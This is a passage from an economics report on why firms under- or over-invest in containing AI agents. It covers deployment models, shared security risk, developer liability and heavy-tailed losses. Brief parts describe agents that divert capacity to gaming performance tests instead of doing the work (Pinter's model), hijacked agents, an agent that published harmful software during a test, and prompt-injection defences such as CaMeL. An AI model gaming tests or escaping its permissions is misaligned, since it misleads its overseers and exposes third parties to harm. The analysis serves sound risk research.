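The jump occurs because each improvement in containment makes the next one more valuable. At λ = 2, the firm deploys so little AI that lowering λ raises profit by only about 1 unit per unit of λ. At λ = 1, it deploys twice as much, and the gain is about 3.1. No real firm can bring λ to zero, but a modest fall in the cost of reorganising could still cause a large change in containment.

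### When others bear part of the loss

As before, γ is the outside loss divided by the firm's own loss (Choi writes e). A planner who sets both deployment and defence for everyone's benefit solves the firm's problem with λ replaced by (1 + γ)λ, and so chooses

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + γ)λθ)

as long as the result is positive and (1 + γ)λθ is above 1. This is what economists call the first-best outcome.

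A regulator might be able to limit deployment but have no control over defence. The firm would then go on defending each unit only as much as suits itself. The best limit is

α = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + γ)√(λθ),

again if positive and if λθ is above 1. This second-best limit is never higher than the planner's choice, because each unit of deployment does more harm when the firm underdefends it.

For finance, Choi sets γ at 1, so others lose as much as the firm does. At θ = 2, the formulas give these results.

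| Who decides | Deployment | Chance of an incident | Firm's profit | Outside loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 1.84 | 0.63 | 1.69 | 2.91 | −1.22 |
| A regulator who limits deployment | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| A planner who sets both | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The firm deploys less than half of the 4 it would choose without risk, but still seven times as much as the regulator would allow, and others lose more than the firm gains. The regulator's limit prevents most of the harm but secures only about a quarter of the planner's benefit. The planner permits twice as much AI as the regulator because it can also require stronger defence. In healthcare, where Choi sets γ at 1.5, neither the planner nor the regulator would allow any deployment.

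Outside losses also extend the range over which better AI calls for less deployment. The planner's turning point is (1 + γ)λ, which is 2.5 in finance, compared with 1.25 for the firm. When capability rises a little above 2, the finance firm expands its use of AI, although society would be better off if it cut back.

Better containment can increase the harm to others, because the firm responds by deploying more. The maintenance firm's γ is 3. With the older agent and current containment, its incidents would cost others $900,000 a year on average. With the newer agent and better containment, they would cost others about $1.84 million. Keeping the older agent and improving containment would reduce the figure to $600,000, but the firm prefers to upgrade. In all three cases, the loss to others exceeds the firm's profit, so the firm and others combined are worse off than if the firm used no agent.

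This follows from Choi's formulas, although Choi emphasises the gains from better containment. As containment improves, the expected outside loss from the newer agent rises until λ drops below about 0.78, and then falls. In the earlier models, containment always protected third parties because the agent's job stayed the same.

### Does capability have to bring authority?

All the results so far assume that a firm can't use a better system without giving it more access. To relax this assumption, Choi replaces θ in the damage with θ raised to a power, which we call s. The main model has s = 1. When s is 0, authority exposure doesn't depend on capability, and every improvement in the AI raises deployment by the same amount.

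Intermediate values of s matter more, because firms can probably separate exposure from capability to some extent. If exposure grew with the square root of capability (s = 0.5), the healthcare firm's turning point would fall from 2 to about 0.63, and almost all improvements would lead it to deploy more. If exposure grew faster than capability (s = 1.5), the firm would stop using AI altogether at a capability of about 2.3. Whether the result is a serious obstacle therefore depends on how strongly exposure is linked to capability. Choi acknowledges that no dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability.

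Some products already separate the two. As *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes, Claude Code is read-only by default and asks the user before writing anything. CaMeL, the defence against prompt injection, goes further by requiring its agent to obtain a temporary pass from conventional software before taking any action with side effects, so a hijacked model cannot grant itself more permissions. However, narrow permissions can also block legitimate tasks, as Noyan found.

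Surveys of firms give mixed evidence. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 60 technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited AI agents to looking things up, and no company let them act fully on their own. Yet the wholesale firms used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a separate survey of practitioners, which found that 68% of those who deploy agents restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person steps in.

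These figures show that firms can use AI widely and still withhold authority, which is evidence against assuming that α and authority go together. But Choi's claim is about the most valuable uses, such as an agent that carries out a repair instead of suggesting one. Firms that allow only look-up access may be forgoing those uses because they can't contain them. The wholesale firms were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as a five-year goal, which suggests that they see value in the authority they now withhold. Teleport's survey found broad access, which suggests that AI use and authority are strongly linked in many other firms.

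### The breach-cost figures

Choi bases λ on IBM's 2024 estimates of the cost of a data breach: $3.48 million in retail, $5.56 million in industrial firms, $6.08 million in finance and $9.77 million in healthcare. Choi sets λ to 1 at the global average of $4.88 million. Since 1 is also the threshold above which better AI can reduce deployment, this scaling puts every industry with above-average costs over the threshold. If Choi had set the average at 0.4, healthcare would have a λ of 0.8 and none of the four industries would show the effect.

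Choi presents the figures as an ordering of industries and says that the position of each threshold depends on how one scales the numbers. The ordering is also weak because IBM's figures describe data breaches in general. A hospital's agent that can only draft letters could do less harm than a retailer's agent that controls the payment system. Some industries could still face the problem despite these doubts. But the claim that finance should turn down a system with θ = 2 has almost no empirical content, particularly as the margin is only 4% of profit.

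### Attackers, defenders and rivals

Attackers in the model don't respond to anything the firm does. Choi expects that if they also became more capable as AI improved, better AI would reduce deployment over a wider range. The main model also assumes that a firm can keep its incident probability constant by expanding its defences in proportion to deployment. But an attacker needs only one way in, so each new connection may be harder to protect than the last. The probability of an incident would then rise with deployment even under the best defence, which could also strengthen the result.

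AI can also help the defender, which the model leaves out. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* predicts that AI tools will help overstretched security teams detect threats, repair weaknesses and respond to incidents. If those tools made λ inversely proportional to capability, λθ would stay constant and deployment would rise with every improvement in AI. If they made λ inversely proportional to the square root of capability, the effect would be the same as setting s to 0.5.

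Which side gains more may change over time. The National Academies judge that, for a while, attackers are likely to advance faster than defenders can adapt. AI can readily speed up finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, but checking alerts and coordinating repairs across teams is harder to speed up. Co-author Paul England calls the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic". If this is right, Choi's result may describe the next few years better than later ones, and a firm that keeps an older system now should expect to revisit that choice.

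The model also includes only one firm. A hospital group that would profit from keeping its older system might upgrade anyway if its rivals did. Choi mentions this possibility, which would weaken the sandboxing trap and leave more systems exposed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that firms may be unable to give up even marginal efficiencies once competitors adopt AI, provided the gain covers the cost of adoption. On that view, a small loss like the one in finance would probably not hold firms back for long.

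Prices can also affect whether firms deploy more or less AI than is best for everyone. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. With a single sector, firms can invest too much in AI because each ignores its effect on that common risk. But in an example with two sectors, software and devices, more AI in the device sector makes software scarce and expensive. This makes useful work more rewarding for the software agents, so they divert less capacity, and the market invests too little in AI. Choi's finding that firms never deploy less than is best for everyone may therefore not carry over to a whole economy.

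### Do high-loss sectors deploy less?

Nobody appears to have tested Choi's model directly. It predicts that as AI improves, deployment will rise less in high-loss sectors than in others, or will fall, and that this difference will be smaller among firms with strong controls. Choi says it would count against the model if deployment rose steadily as AI improved among high-loss firms that cannot separate capability from authority.

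Data on AI use seem to contradict Choi's industry table, in which retail deploys more than finance at every level of capability. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses reported using AI in early May, compared with about 14% in retail and 19.8% nationally. Among very large finance firms, use reaches 50% to 60%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that generative AI use among workers is also heaviest in financial and professional services.

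The contradiction is weak, because Choi gives every industry the same readiness (μ). Deployment rises one for one with μ, so at θ = 2 finance would match retail if its μ were only 2.78 instead of 2. Banks and insurers have plenty of digital data and routine analysis, which could easily account for the difference. The Census figures also count a business that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one whose agent has administrator rights.

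Changes over time test the model more directly, but they are no easier to interpret. Between 2023 and 2025, while models improved a great deal, the share of US health care businesses using AI to produce goods or services more than tripled, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. The model's healthcare firm does the opposite, retreating from 1.50 to 1.00. The difference could mean that the model is wrong about health care, that hospitals became readier to use AI, or that they adopted mainly tools with little authority. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that among large organisations in general, 40% of respondents were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

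Choi also sketches a version with several kinds of AI use, in which firms with weak containment move towards uses that need little authority. Some survey results fit this. Knowledge management was one of the more common uses of agents in healthcare in 2025, reported by 14% of respondents in McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. PYMNTS's *Financial Firms Put AI to Work Across 27 Tasks, Study Finds* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 60 executives, in which at least half of the financial firms used AI in 27 of 75 tasks, while at least half of the healthcare firms used it in only 10. Within finance, 65% used AI for revenue recognition but only 20% for verifying customers' identities. PYMNTS attributes the pattern to how easily firms can check the output, which would produce much the same figures even if authority exposure played no part.

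## How other firms' choices change a firm's own incentive

The models so far include the harm a firm's incidents do to other people but leave out the harm other parties' incidents can do to the firm. The maintenance firm's agent might install an update that a supplier's agent wrote, or act on a request from a customer's agent. Harm that arrives through an approved channel can get past good containment, so the firm's own spending on containment protects it less when its partners are careless. Firms also compete for customers and buy AI models from the same developers, and both affect how much containment is worth to them.

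### Two firms that can harm each other

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study firms whose risk depends on what other firms do. A firm that protects itself removes the risk from its own operations, but an unprotected firm can still pass harm on to it. Their main example is airline baggage. Airlines could screen the bags they checked in, but almost none screened bags transferred from other carriers. They note that the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a transferred bag first checked in at Malta.

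Suppose two identical firms use AI agents. Each year, a firm without containment has a probability p of causing itself an incident and a probability q of passing one on to the other firm. An incident costs the victim L, and a second incident adds nothing to the loss. Containment costs c a year and reduces the buyer's p and q to zero. Each firm's expected cost is then as follows.

| | Other firm protects | Other firm doesn't protect |
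|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | c | c + qL |
| This firm doesn't protect | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor 1 − p appears because harm from outside matters only if the firm hasn't already suffered the loss. If the other firm protects, protection pays when c is below pL. If the other firm doesn't, it pays when

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, or c < pL(1 − q).

With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = $2 million, the two thresholds are $400,000 and $360,000. Suppose protection costs $380,000. If both firms protect, each pays $380,000, and neither would save money by stopping. If neither protects, each expects to lose $560,000. A firm that protected itself alone would pay $380,000 and still expect to lose $200,000 to the other firm's incidents, for a total $20,000 higher than if it did nothing. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although each firm loses $180,000 more on average when neither protects than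 when both do.

| Cost of protection | What the firms do | What would be best for both |
|---|---|---|
| Below $360,000 | Both protect | Both protect |
| $360,000 to $400,000 | Both protect or neither does | Both protect |
| $400,000 to $560,000 | Neither protects | Both protect |
| Above $560,000 | Neither protects | Neither protects |

If protection costs between $360,000 and $400,000, each firm will protect itself if it expects the other to do so, so a credible promise is enough. If it costs between $400,000 and $560,000, each firm saves money by staying unprotected whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms would need a binding agreement for both to protect themselves.

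The $40,000 difference between the thresholds equals pqL, the part of a firm's own expected loss that protection doesn't prevent because the other firm's incident would have caused the loss anyway. The difference exists only because the loss can happen just once. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends this assumption to firms that differ from one another. If two incidents cost twice as much as one, an unprotected firm next to another unprotected firm would expect to lose pL + qL, and protection would be worth buying whenever c was below pL, whatever the other firm did. The model therefore suits the leak of a customer list, which a firm can suffer only once, better than downtime.

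### What spreads, and how far

With two firms, the effect is modest. Whether it grows with more firms depends on what they pass to each other. A bomb explodes only once, so each extra airline adds a possible source but also a possible target. If q is the chance that an unprotected airline passes a bomb to any of the others, the lower threshold stays between $360,000 and $362,000 however many airlines there are.

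A computer virus can damage every machine it reaches. If q is now the chance that an unprotected firm infects any particular other firm, and n is the number of firms, protecting alone pays only if

c < pL(1 − q)^(n − 1).

The threshold falls to about $155,000 with ten firms and $2,300 with fifty. In a large enough network, protection would have to cost almost nothing for a firm to buy it while every other firm stays exposed.

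An agent that breaks into a single company's database resembles the bomb, while the harmful software that Anthropic's agent published during a test is closer to the virus, because it ran on 15 systems. The virus is probably the better comparison for many deployments, since agents at different firms often share tools and updates. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly concludes that when agents can infect one another, firms underinvest in prevention, and that the shortfall is proportional to how far harm can travel through the system.

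The formula assumes that every unprotected firm can reach every other. In Kunreuther and Heal's apartment fire example, flames usually reach only nearby flats, so residents have more reason to install sprinklers. A firm exposed to three unprotected partners instead of nine would pay up to $292,000 for protection. Cutting needless connections between firms therefore reduces the risk directly and makes each firm's own containment more worthwhile.

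A firm can also screen what it receives from other firms. The Israeli airline El Al screened bags transferred from other airlines, and a deployer could likewise treat everything from another firm's agent as untrusted. That would make connected agents less useful, which the model doesn't account for.

### Tipping

Suppose ten firms belong to a virus-type network and protection costs each firm $200,000. A firm would pay up to $155,000 for protection if no other firm protected itself, and up to $400,000 if all the others did. "All protect" and "none protect" are therefore both stable. The next table shows how a firm's willingness to pay rises as more of the others protect themselves.

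| Unprotected firms among the other nine | Most the firm would pay for protection |
|---|---|
| 9 | $155,000 |
| 7 | $191,000 |
| 6 | $213,000 |
| 3 | $292,000 |
| 0 | $400,000 |

Once three firms protect themselves, each of the other seven gains by doing the same. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, a term they take from Thomas Schelling. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) set out general conditions for tipping and look for the smallest group of firms whose protection would lead the rest to follow. Getting that group to protect itself is the cheapest way to move every firm to the better outcome.

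The three firms have good reason to act together, because doing so would immediately cut each firm's expected cost from $1.38 million to $1.24 million, and then to $200,000 once the others joined. Until then, any one of the three could save about $9,000 a year by dropping out, so they would need some commitment to stay in.

A trade association could supply that commitment. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have required its members to screen bags and refuse transfers from airlines that didn't. Large companies could similarly refuse to connect their systems to agents that lack agreed limits, though they would need a way to check those limits. A firm whose protection costs more than $400,000 still won't follow.

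### The weakest firm or the total effort

One firm's protection can also discourage other firms from protecting themselves, just as you have less reason to get vaccinated if everyone around you is. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the outcome depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

Suppose several firms rely on the same open-source filter to protect their agents, and the chance of an incident depends on their total spending on it. Each firm has the maintenance firm's curve and would lose $2 million in an incident. Each wants the total to reach $100,000, so nobody adds more once it gets there. The total is therefore $100,000 whether there are two firms or ten, although the total that is best for the group rises from $183,000 with two firms to $532,000 with ten. When firms differ, the one with the most to gain per dollar pays for everything and the others use the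 filter for free.

If safety depends on the least careful firm, as it might when any of several firms' agents can open a shared database, no firm gains by spending more than the lowest spender. If the firms are identical, spending $100,000 each is stable and best for everyone, but any lower amount, including zero, is also stable if they all spend it.

A partner with little to lose does more damage here. If the maintenance firm shares the database with a firm that would lose only $1 million, the partner will spend at most $41,000. The maintenance firm will then stop at $41,000 too, because spending more would achieve nothing. Together, the two firms would do best by spending $73,000 each. They could reach that level if the maintenance firm paid between $6,000 and $20,000 towards its partner's costs, which would leave both better off.

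As more firms with different costs join, a system that depends on total effort tends to become safer, because it is more likely to include a firm that can provide protection cheaply, while a system that depends on its weakest member tends to become less safe. Varian also finds that if one firm first announces how much it will spend to protect a shared database, the others will match it as far as their own interests allow, so the firms reach the best of the stable outcomes. With a shared filter, the first firm can announce that it will spend nothing and leave the others to pay for protection. Public commitments to containment are therefore more useful when a single weak firm can expose the rest.

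### The chain from developer to deployer

Deployers also depend on the developer's choices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each deployer then negotiates an access fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. Only the deployers pay for accidents, but the developer still has a reason to prevent them because it can charge more for a safer model.

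A deployer's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of training data the developer uses, k is the amount the deployer adds, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general-purpose data help less with a particular firm's work. The exponent β measures how fast accidents fall as training grows. Tsoy notes that this is one of the curves Gordon and Loeb used, although the reasons for choosing it differ.

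Competing deployers do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, and much of what it gains in this way is their loss. Let m be the number of deployers and σ the similarity of their products, from 0 to 1 (Tsoy writes γ). A deployer then values a cut in its accident costs at

(2 + σ(m − 2)) / (2 − σ)

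times what the cut is worth to the industry. With five deployers and σ = 0.5, this is about 2.3. If β is 1, their models end up with 53% more safety data than the industry would choose.

This comparison is with industry profit, and the result changes when customers count too. Tsoy also calculates the investment level that maximises profits plus customers' benefits from the product, before subtracting the harm accidents do to customers. Two deployers never exceed that level, and five exceed it only if σ is above about 0.59. An appendix includes the harm to customers, and its formulas imply that if training can remove nearly all the harm, deployers always invest too little once the preventable harm to customers is as large as the deployers' own preventable cost. For the maintenance firm, the loss to others is three times its own.

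More competition can also reduce safety in absolute terms, because each deployer sells less and has less profit to protect. With σ = 0.5 and β = 1, raising the number of deployers from two to ten lowers the safety level they choose by about a third. Deployers can thus spend more on safety than is best for the industry and still produce less safety than fewer firms would.

The developer may invest too little because its training helps every deployer, while its fees capture only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer charges subscriptions and has half of the bargaining power, and that ρ is 0.5. If the deployers also do some training, the developer uses a quarter of the training data that would be best for the industry. The deployers make up the shortfall, so the final models are just as safe, but each deployer repeats work that the developer could have done once. The final models can be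 less safe when deployers leave all the training to the developer.

Making the developer liable may not change this. If a regulator moves part of an existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer adds the expected cost to its fees, and everyone's training and profits stay the same. Tsoy derives this for a case in which the developer and each deployer negotiate both the fee and the deployer's training. The result is less certain for a small firm that accepts standard terms online, because it negotiates neither. Adding new liability, rather than transferring existing liability, gives both sides more reason to train but also reduces their profits and sales, and either effect can be larger.

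In Tsoy's extension of the model, competition between developers mostly lowers fees and doesn't change how much safety training anyone does. Deployers that switch to a freely available model generally end up less safe, because they lose the benefit of the developer's extra training.

Tsoy's results are about safety training, which in this model never makes the AI less useful, and they exclude catastrophic risks. Containment is different because it can slow down every job. In Tsoy's equations, competition makes every cost per job matter more, so the cost of a delay still offsets an equal saving from fewer accidents. Competition should therefore strengthen the incentive for one-off spending, such as building a sandbox, but not for restrictions whose main drawback is slower work.

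### Agents that raise a common risk

Firms can endanger each other even if their agents never interact. The agents in Pinter's model, which divert computing capacity from useful work, might spend it on passing performance tests without delivering the software that the tests are supposed to check. Each agent's objective includes both its firm's profit and the test score. If all agents together divert an amount X, the probability of a loss that destroys part of everyone's income is

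1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. Investors take this risk as given, because each firm is too small to change X noticeably.

Market prices partly limit how much capacity the agents divert from useful work. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they hire less and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws agents back to it. But the common loss reduces profits without affecting test scores, so a higher risk of that loss makes useful work less attractive relative to raising test scores.

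If this second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion, much as the two firms could settle on protection or no protection. In one of Pinter's illustrations, agents divert about 3% of capacity in the better outcome and 87% in the worse one. Under the formula, the probability of the common loss is roughly 14% in the better outcome and 99% in the worse one.

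Firms can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make it harder for an agent to score well without doing the work. Pinter shows that when all firms check more, useful output grows and firms compete for workers, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and partly undo the effect of the checks. If there were no common risk, firms would check slightly too much, because each expects a return at current wages that it won't get when all the others check more too. The common risk means that extra checking also protects everyone else, and that benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

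Moving money from AI capacity to checking has a clearer result. If every firm shifts a small amount, better checking makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output hardly changes, while diversion and the common risk both fall and people are better off. Pinter proves this only for small shifts from the firms' own preferred choices, and only where the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. The result suggests that a firm about to buy more agents could do more good by spending the last part of that budget on supervising the ones it has.

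The real strength of the feedback is unknown. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers, which are guesses rather than measurements, imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the common loss has a probability of 0.1% to 1.3%, and that feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, in two of which the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83%.

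Pinter finds that diversion can either increase or fall when one provider directs many firms' agents. The provider would have a reason to limit the risk to all its clients, but it would also take into account that useful AI work raises the wages they pay.

### Platforms that can shut an agent out

Sometimes another firm decides how contained an agent is. An agent that shops or sends messages for someone works inside that person's account on a platform, and the platform can block it. *Delegation Rights*, the economic model of such agents mentioned earlier, examines how the user, the agent's provider and the platform bargain over the gains after each has made investments that are worth much less elsewhere. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform builds defences against fraud.

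If the platform may block any agent, it can wait until the user and provider have invested and then demand a large share of the value, which economists call hold-up. Suppose adapting an agent costs the user and provider $100,000 and creates $180,000 of value. If they expect the platform to take half, they won't invest, because they would get back only $90,000.

Giving users a right to use agents greatly reduces the platform's power to do this. But the provider then spends too little on safety, because others bear some of the harm. *Delegation Rights* proposes a conditional right instead. The platform must admit any agent that meets a verifiable standard and may refuse any that doesn't. The standard covers revocable permission, records that auditors can inspect, limits on how often the agent sends requests, and similar matters.

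This gives a provider a selfish reason to contain its agent, because contained agents get access. In the paper's simulations, the conditional right wastes less value than either simpler rule, but the parameters are illustrative. Platform control can still be better where privacy or the security of the platform's systems matters most, and a user's right can be better where the user and the agent create most of the value.

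The model also makes real-world restrictions harder to interpret. A platform that blocks agents may be protecting its other users, or protecting its advertising revenue from agents that don't view ads. The same block can do both, so the number of blocked agents is a poor measure of how much safety the blocks provide.

### Does competition weaken containment?

Research on ordinary cybersecurity gives reasons to expect either result. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025) reviews models in which firms overspend to divert attackers to less protected rivals. This could happen with agents that attackers try to hijack, but an agent's own mistakes don't move to another firm when one firm improves its defences.

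Other models in the review suggest that firms spend too little on security. When customers can judge only the average security of a market, a firm's incentive to improve falls as the number of competitors grows. The incentive is also weaker when customers stay loyal whatever happens. In one model, firms that charge their customers provide too little security because providing more would intensify price competition, while firms funded by advertising provide too much.

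Few of the maintenance firm's paying customers can inspect its agent's permissions, so competition will probably weaken its containment, especially the parts that slow repairs or protect people who aren't customers. Competition could strengthen containment at a firm with a few large clients who can inspect its systems.

The evidence is much thinner than the theory. Abrardi and colleagues report that nearly 90% of Italian companies in a Bank of Italy survey recognised the risk of cyberattacks, while an earlier study put median spending on cybersecurity at only €4,530, about 15% of a typical worker's annual gross pay. They also cite a survey of US executives that found widespread underinvestment. Its researchers attributed this to the difficulty of measuring returns and a habit of waiting to see what happens, neither of which requires competition. Some studies in the review associate a larger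 market share with more security spending, but this may be because large firms are more attractive targets and have more to lose.

No study appears to separate the effect of competition on AI agent containment from other influences. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the July 2026 incidents, which shows that competition doesn't always prevent expensive precautions, but most deployers never face that much public scrutiny. A better test would compare firms that use the same model for similar work but have different numbers of rivals, and would record the limits customers can inspect separately from those they can't. If competition strengthens only visible containment, firms with more rivals should have tighter limits only where customers can inspect them.

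## Losses that are irreversible, correlated or hard to estimate

Every model so far multiplies the probability of an incident by its cost. This works well when past incidents show roughly what the next one will cost and the firm can cover the losses of a bad year. It works less well if one incident can cost more than all the others combined, if the same flaw can affect hundreds of deployments at once, or if nobody can undo the harm.

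### When one loss outweighs the rest

Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds an amount x is

(θ/x)^α.

Here θ is the smallest possible loss, and α, the tail index, measures how quickly larger losses become rarer. (Earlier models used both letters for other things.) If α is 1, losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million. Each tenfold range of losses then adds the same amount to the average, so the average has no upper limit. The average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*).

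No real loss is infinite, so a firm might assume some maximum, M. With α = 1, the average is then

θ × ln(M/θ) / (1 − θ/M).

The table shows how much the maximum matters when the smallest loss is $100,000.

| Tail index (α) | Average if no loss exceeds $10 million | Average if no loss exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $198,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $465,000 | $921,000 |
| 0.7 | $724,000 | $3,470,000 |

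When α is 1, raising the maximum doubles the average, although half of all losses are still below about $200,000. A firm's own records are little help in choosing the maximum, because only about one loss in a hundred exceeds $10 million. A firm with fifty past incidents would more likely than not have seen none that large. Chen and Wang warn that imposing a maximum can give misleading results. They add that if the true average is infinite, the average of past losses never converges, however many losses the firm records.

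The assumed maximum loss can determine which tier of containment is best. Suppose the total losses from the maintenance agent's incidents follow the same curve with α = 1, but start at $1 million. If no loss can exceed $100 million, the average is $4.65 million, and tier B (the container with an allow-list) is best for everyone. If losses can reach $10 billion, the average is $9.21 million, and tier C (the separate machine) is best. The best tier changes from B to C at a maximum of about $610 million. The 37% ceiling on spending doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it is a share of the same average.

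Limiting the size of an incident is especially valuable when losses are heavy-tailed. With α = 1 and a smallest loss of $100,000, a restriction that lowered the largest possible loss from $1 billion to $10 million would halve the average cost of an incident without preventing any incidents. Reinsurers likewise offer only limited cover when α is 1 or less, which keeps their own average loss finite, according to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022).

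Chen and Wang describe how spreading exposure across independent losses can make a very large total loss more likely when the average loss is infinite. With α = 0.7, replacing one deployment with ten independent ones, each with a tenth of the exposure, roughly doubles the chance that the total loss exceeds any very large amount. This is because there are ten chances of a disaster, and each deployment can still cause one by itself. Splitting helps more reliably if each deployment also has a hard limit on the harm it can do.

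### What data on cyber losses show

Studies of ordinary cyber incidents mostly find heavy tails. Chen and Wang cite two that put the tail index α between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concluded that losses from 2008 to 2020 largely had infinite averages, whatever the business sector. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* analysed 60,985 losses that victims reported in complaints. The median was €522, the average €3,477 and the largest €8.07 million, so one loss made up nearly 4% of the total.

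In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 5,000 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into over 150 events that each hit several organisations at once. Events with ten times as many victims were about 5.5 times rarer, which implies an α of about 0.74. They estimated that an event a hundred times the size of the 2023 breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, would occur once in 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate was 621 years.

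Their data could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average. They also counted victims, and dollar losses may grow more slowly than the number of victims. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls in larger breaches, and note that companies switched off their computers as word of the NotPetya attack spread. All these data predate the wide use of AI agents. They make heavy tails plausible for agents, but they don't provide a tail index for a deployer's model.

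### One flaw in many deployments

A few AI models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can reach every application built on it.

Correlation of this kind does not change the expected loss. If 100 firms each run an agent with a 0.2 annual chance of an $8 million incident, the expected total is $160 million a year, whether the incidents are independent or all happen together. If they all happen together, though, there is an $800 million loss in about one year in five and no loss in the others. Multiplying probability by loss understates the problem if joint failures cost more than separate ones, or if somebody can't survive the bad year.

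Joint failures may well cost more, because repair specialists would be overwhelmed and customers would have no working alternative. If that raised the maintenance firm's own loss from $2 million to $3 million, its best containment spending would rise from $100,000 to $145,000. But its own loss could fall, since customers have less reason to leave for a rival whose agent has failed too. So a shared flaw could weaken a firm's incentive to contain its agent while increasing the harm to everyone else.

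Nagaraj and Lee measure losses in bad years with expected shortfall, the average loss across a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose a flaw in a shared model has a 0.5% chance of striking each year and would cost every deployment $1 million. The expected loss per deployment is $5,000 a year, but the average over the worst 1% of years is $500,000, however many deployments there are. If each deployment instead had its own independent flaw, the worst-1% average per deployment would fall towards $5,000 as the number of deployments grew.

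Buying models from several developers may not prevent correlated failures. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. A network allow-list or a read-only account is probably a better safeguard, since a flaw in the model does not disable it. But if most firms use the same sandbox software, a flaw in that software would also be a shared risk.

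Agents that can infect one another create another link between failures. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each compromised agent initially compromises β others on average. Outbreaks stay small if β is below 1. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a share s of all agents, where

s = 1 − e^(−βs).

This share is about 31% when β is 1.2 and 80% when β is 2. If the agents are divided into ten isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches a tenth as many agents, but an attacker who can start one in every group can still reach as many as before.

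### Attacks that come in bursts

Attacks can also cluster, for instance after someone publishes a prompt injection that works. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* models attacks that temporarily make further attacks more likely. In its main example, attacks arrive at a base rate of 27 a year. Each attack raises the rate by 9 a year, and this increase halves about every 17 days, so an attack directly triggers 0.6 others on average. The firm can change its spending at any time, and its protection wears out at 20% a year. Without spending, its expected loss for the year is about $395,000. The best spending policy cuts this to about $142,000, before counting the cost of the protection.

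In the model, getting the average number of attacks right matters far more than getting their timing right. With the expected number held at 61 a year, and for a firm that starts with no protection, the net benefit of the best policy is less than 1% higher than that of a plan that ignores clustering. It is 8% to 11% higher than that of a plan that assumes only the base rate of 27. Recommended spending is higher when attacks cluster more, but the more clustered case in that comparison also has nearly twice as many attacks, about 61 a year against 33.

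Varying the spending over the year beats the best constant rate by 3% to 15%, depending on how much protection the firm already has. Most of this gain seems to come from spending early rather than from reacting to attacks, because the plan that leaves out clustering also puts spending early in the year and does almost as well.

Clustering matters so little here partly because the firm cares only about its average loss, and a breach costs the same on average whether it comes alone or in a burst. But a second breach may cost much more if it arrives while staff are still repairing the damage from the first. In that case, a firm could impose temporary limits, such as requiring approval for all outside connections for a few weeks after an attack on a similar agent. This costs much less than a permanent restriction.

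### Harm that cannot be undone

Nagaraj and Lee argue that for some irreversible harms, no amount of detection or recovery is enough, and the firm must withhold the permission that makes the harm possible. The argument has four main premises:

- The firm sets a limit on its expected shortfall and applies it to the worst of several attack scenarios.
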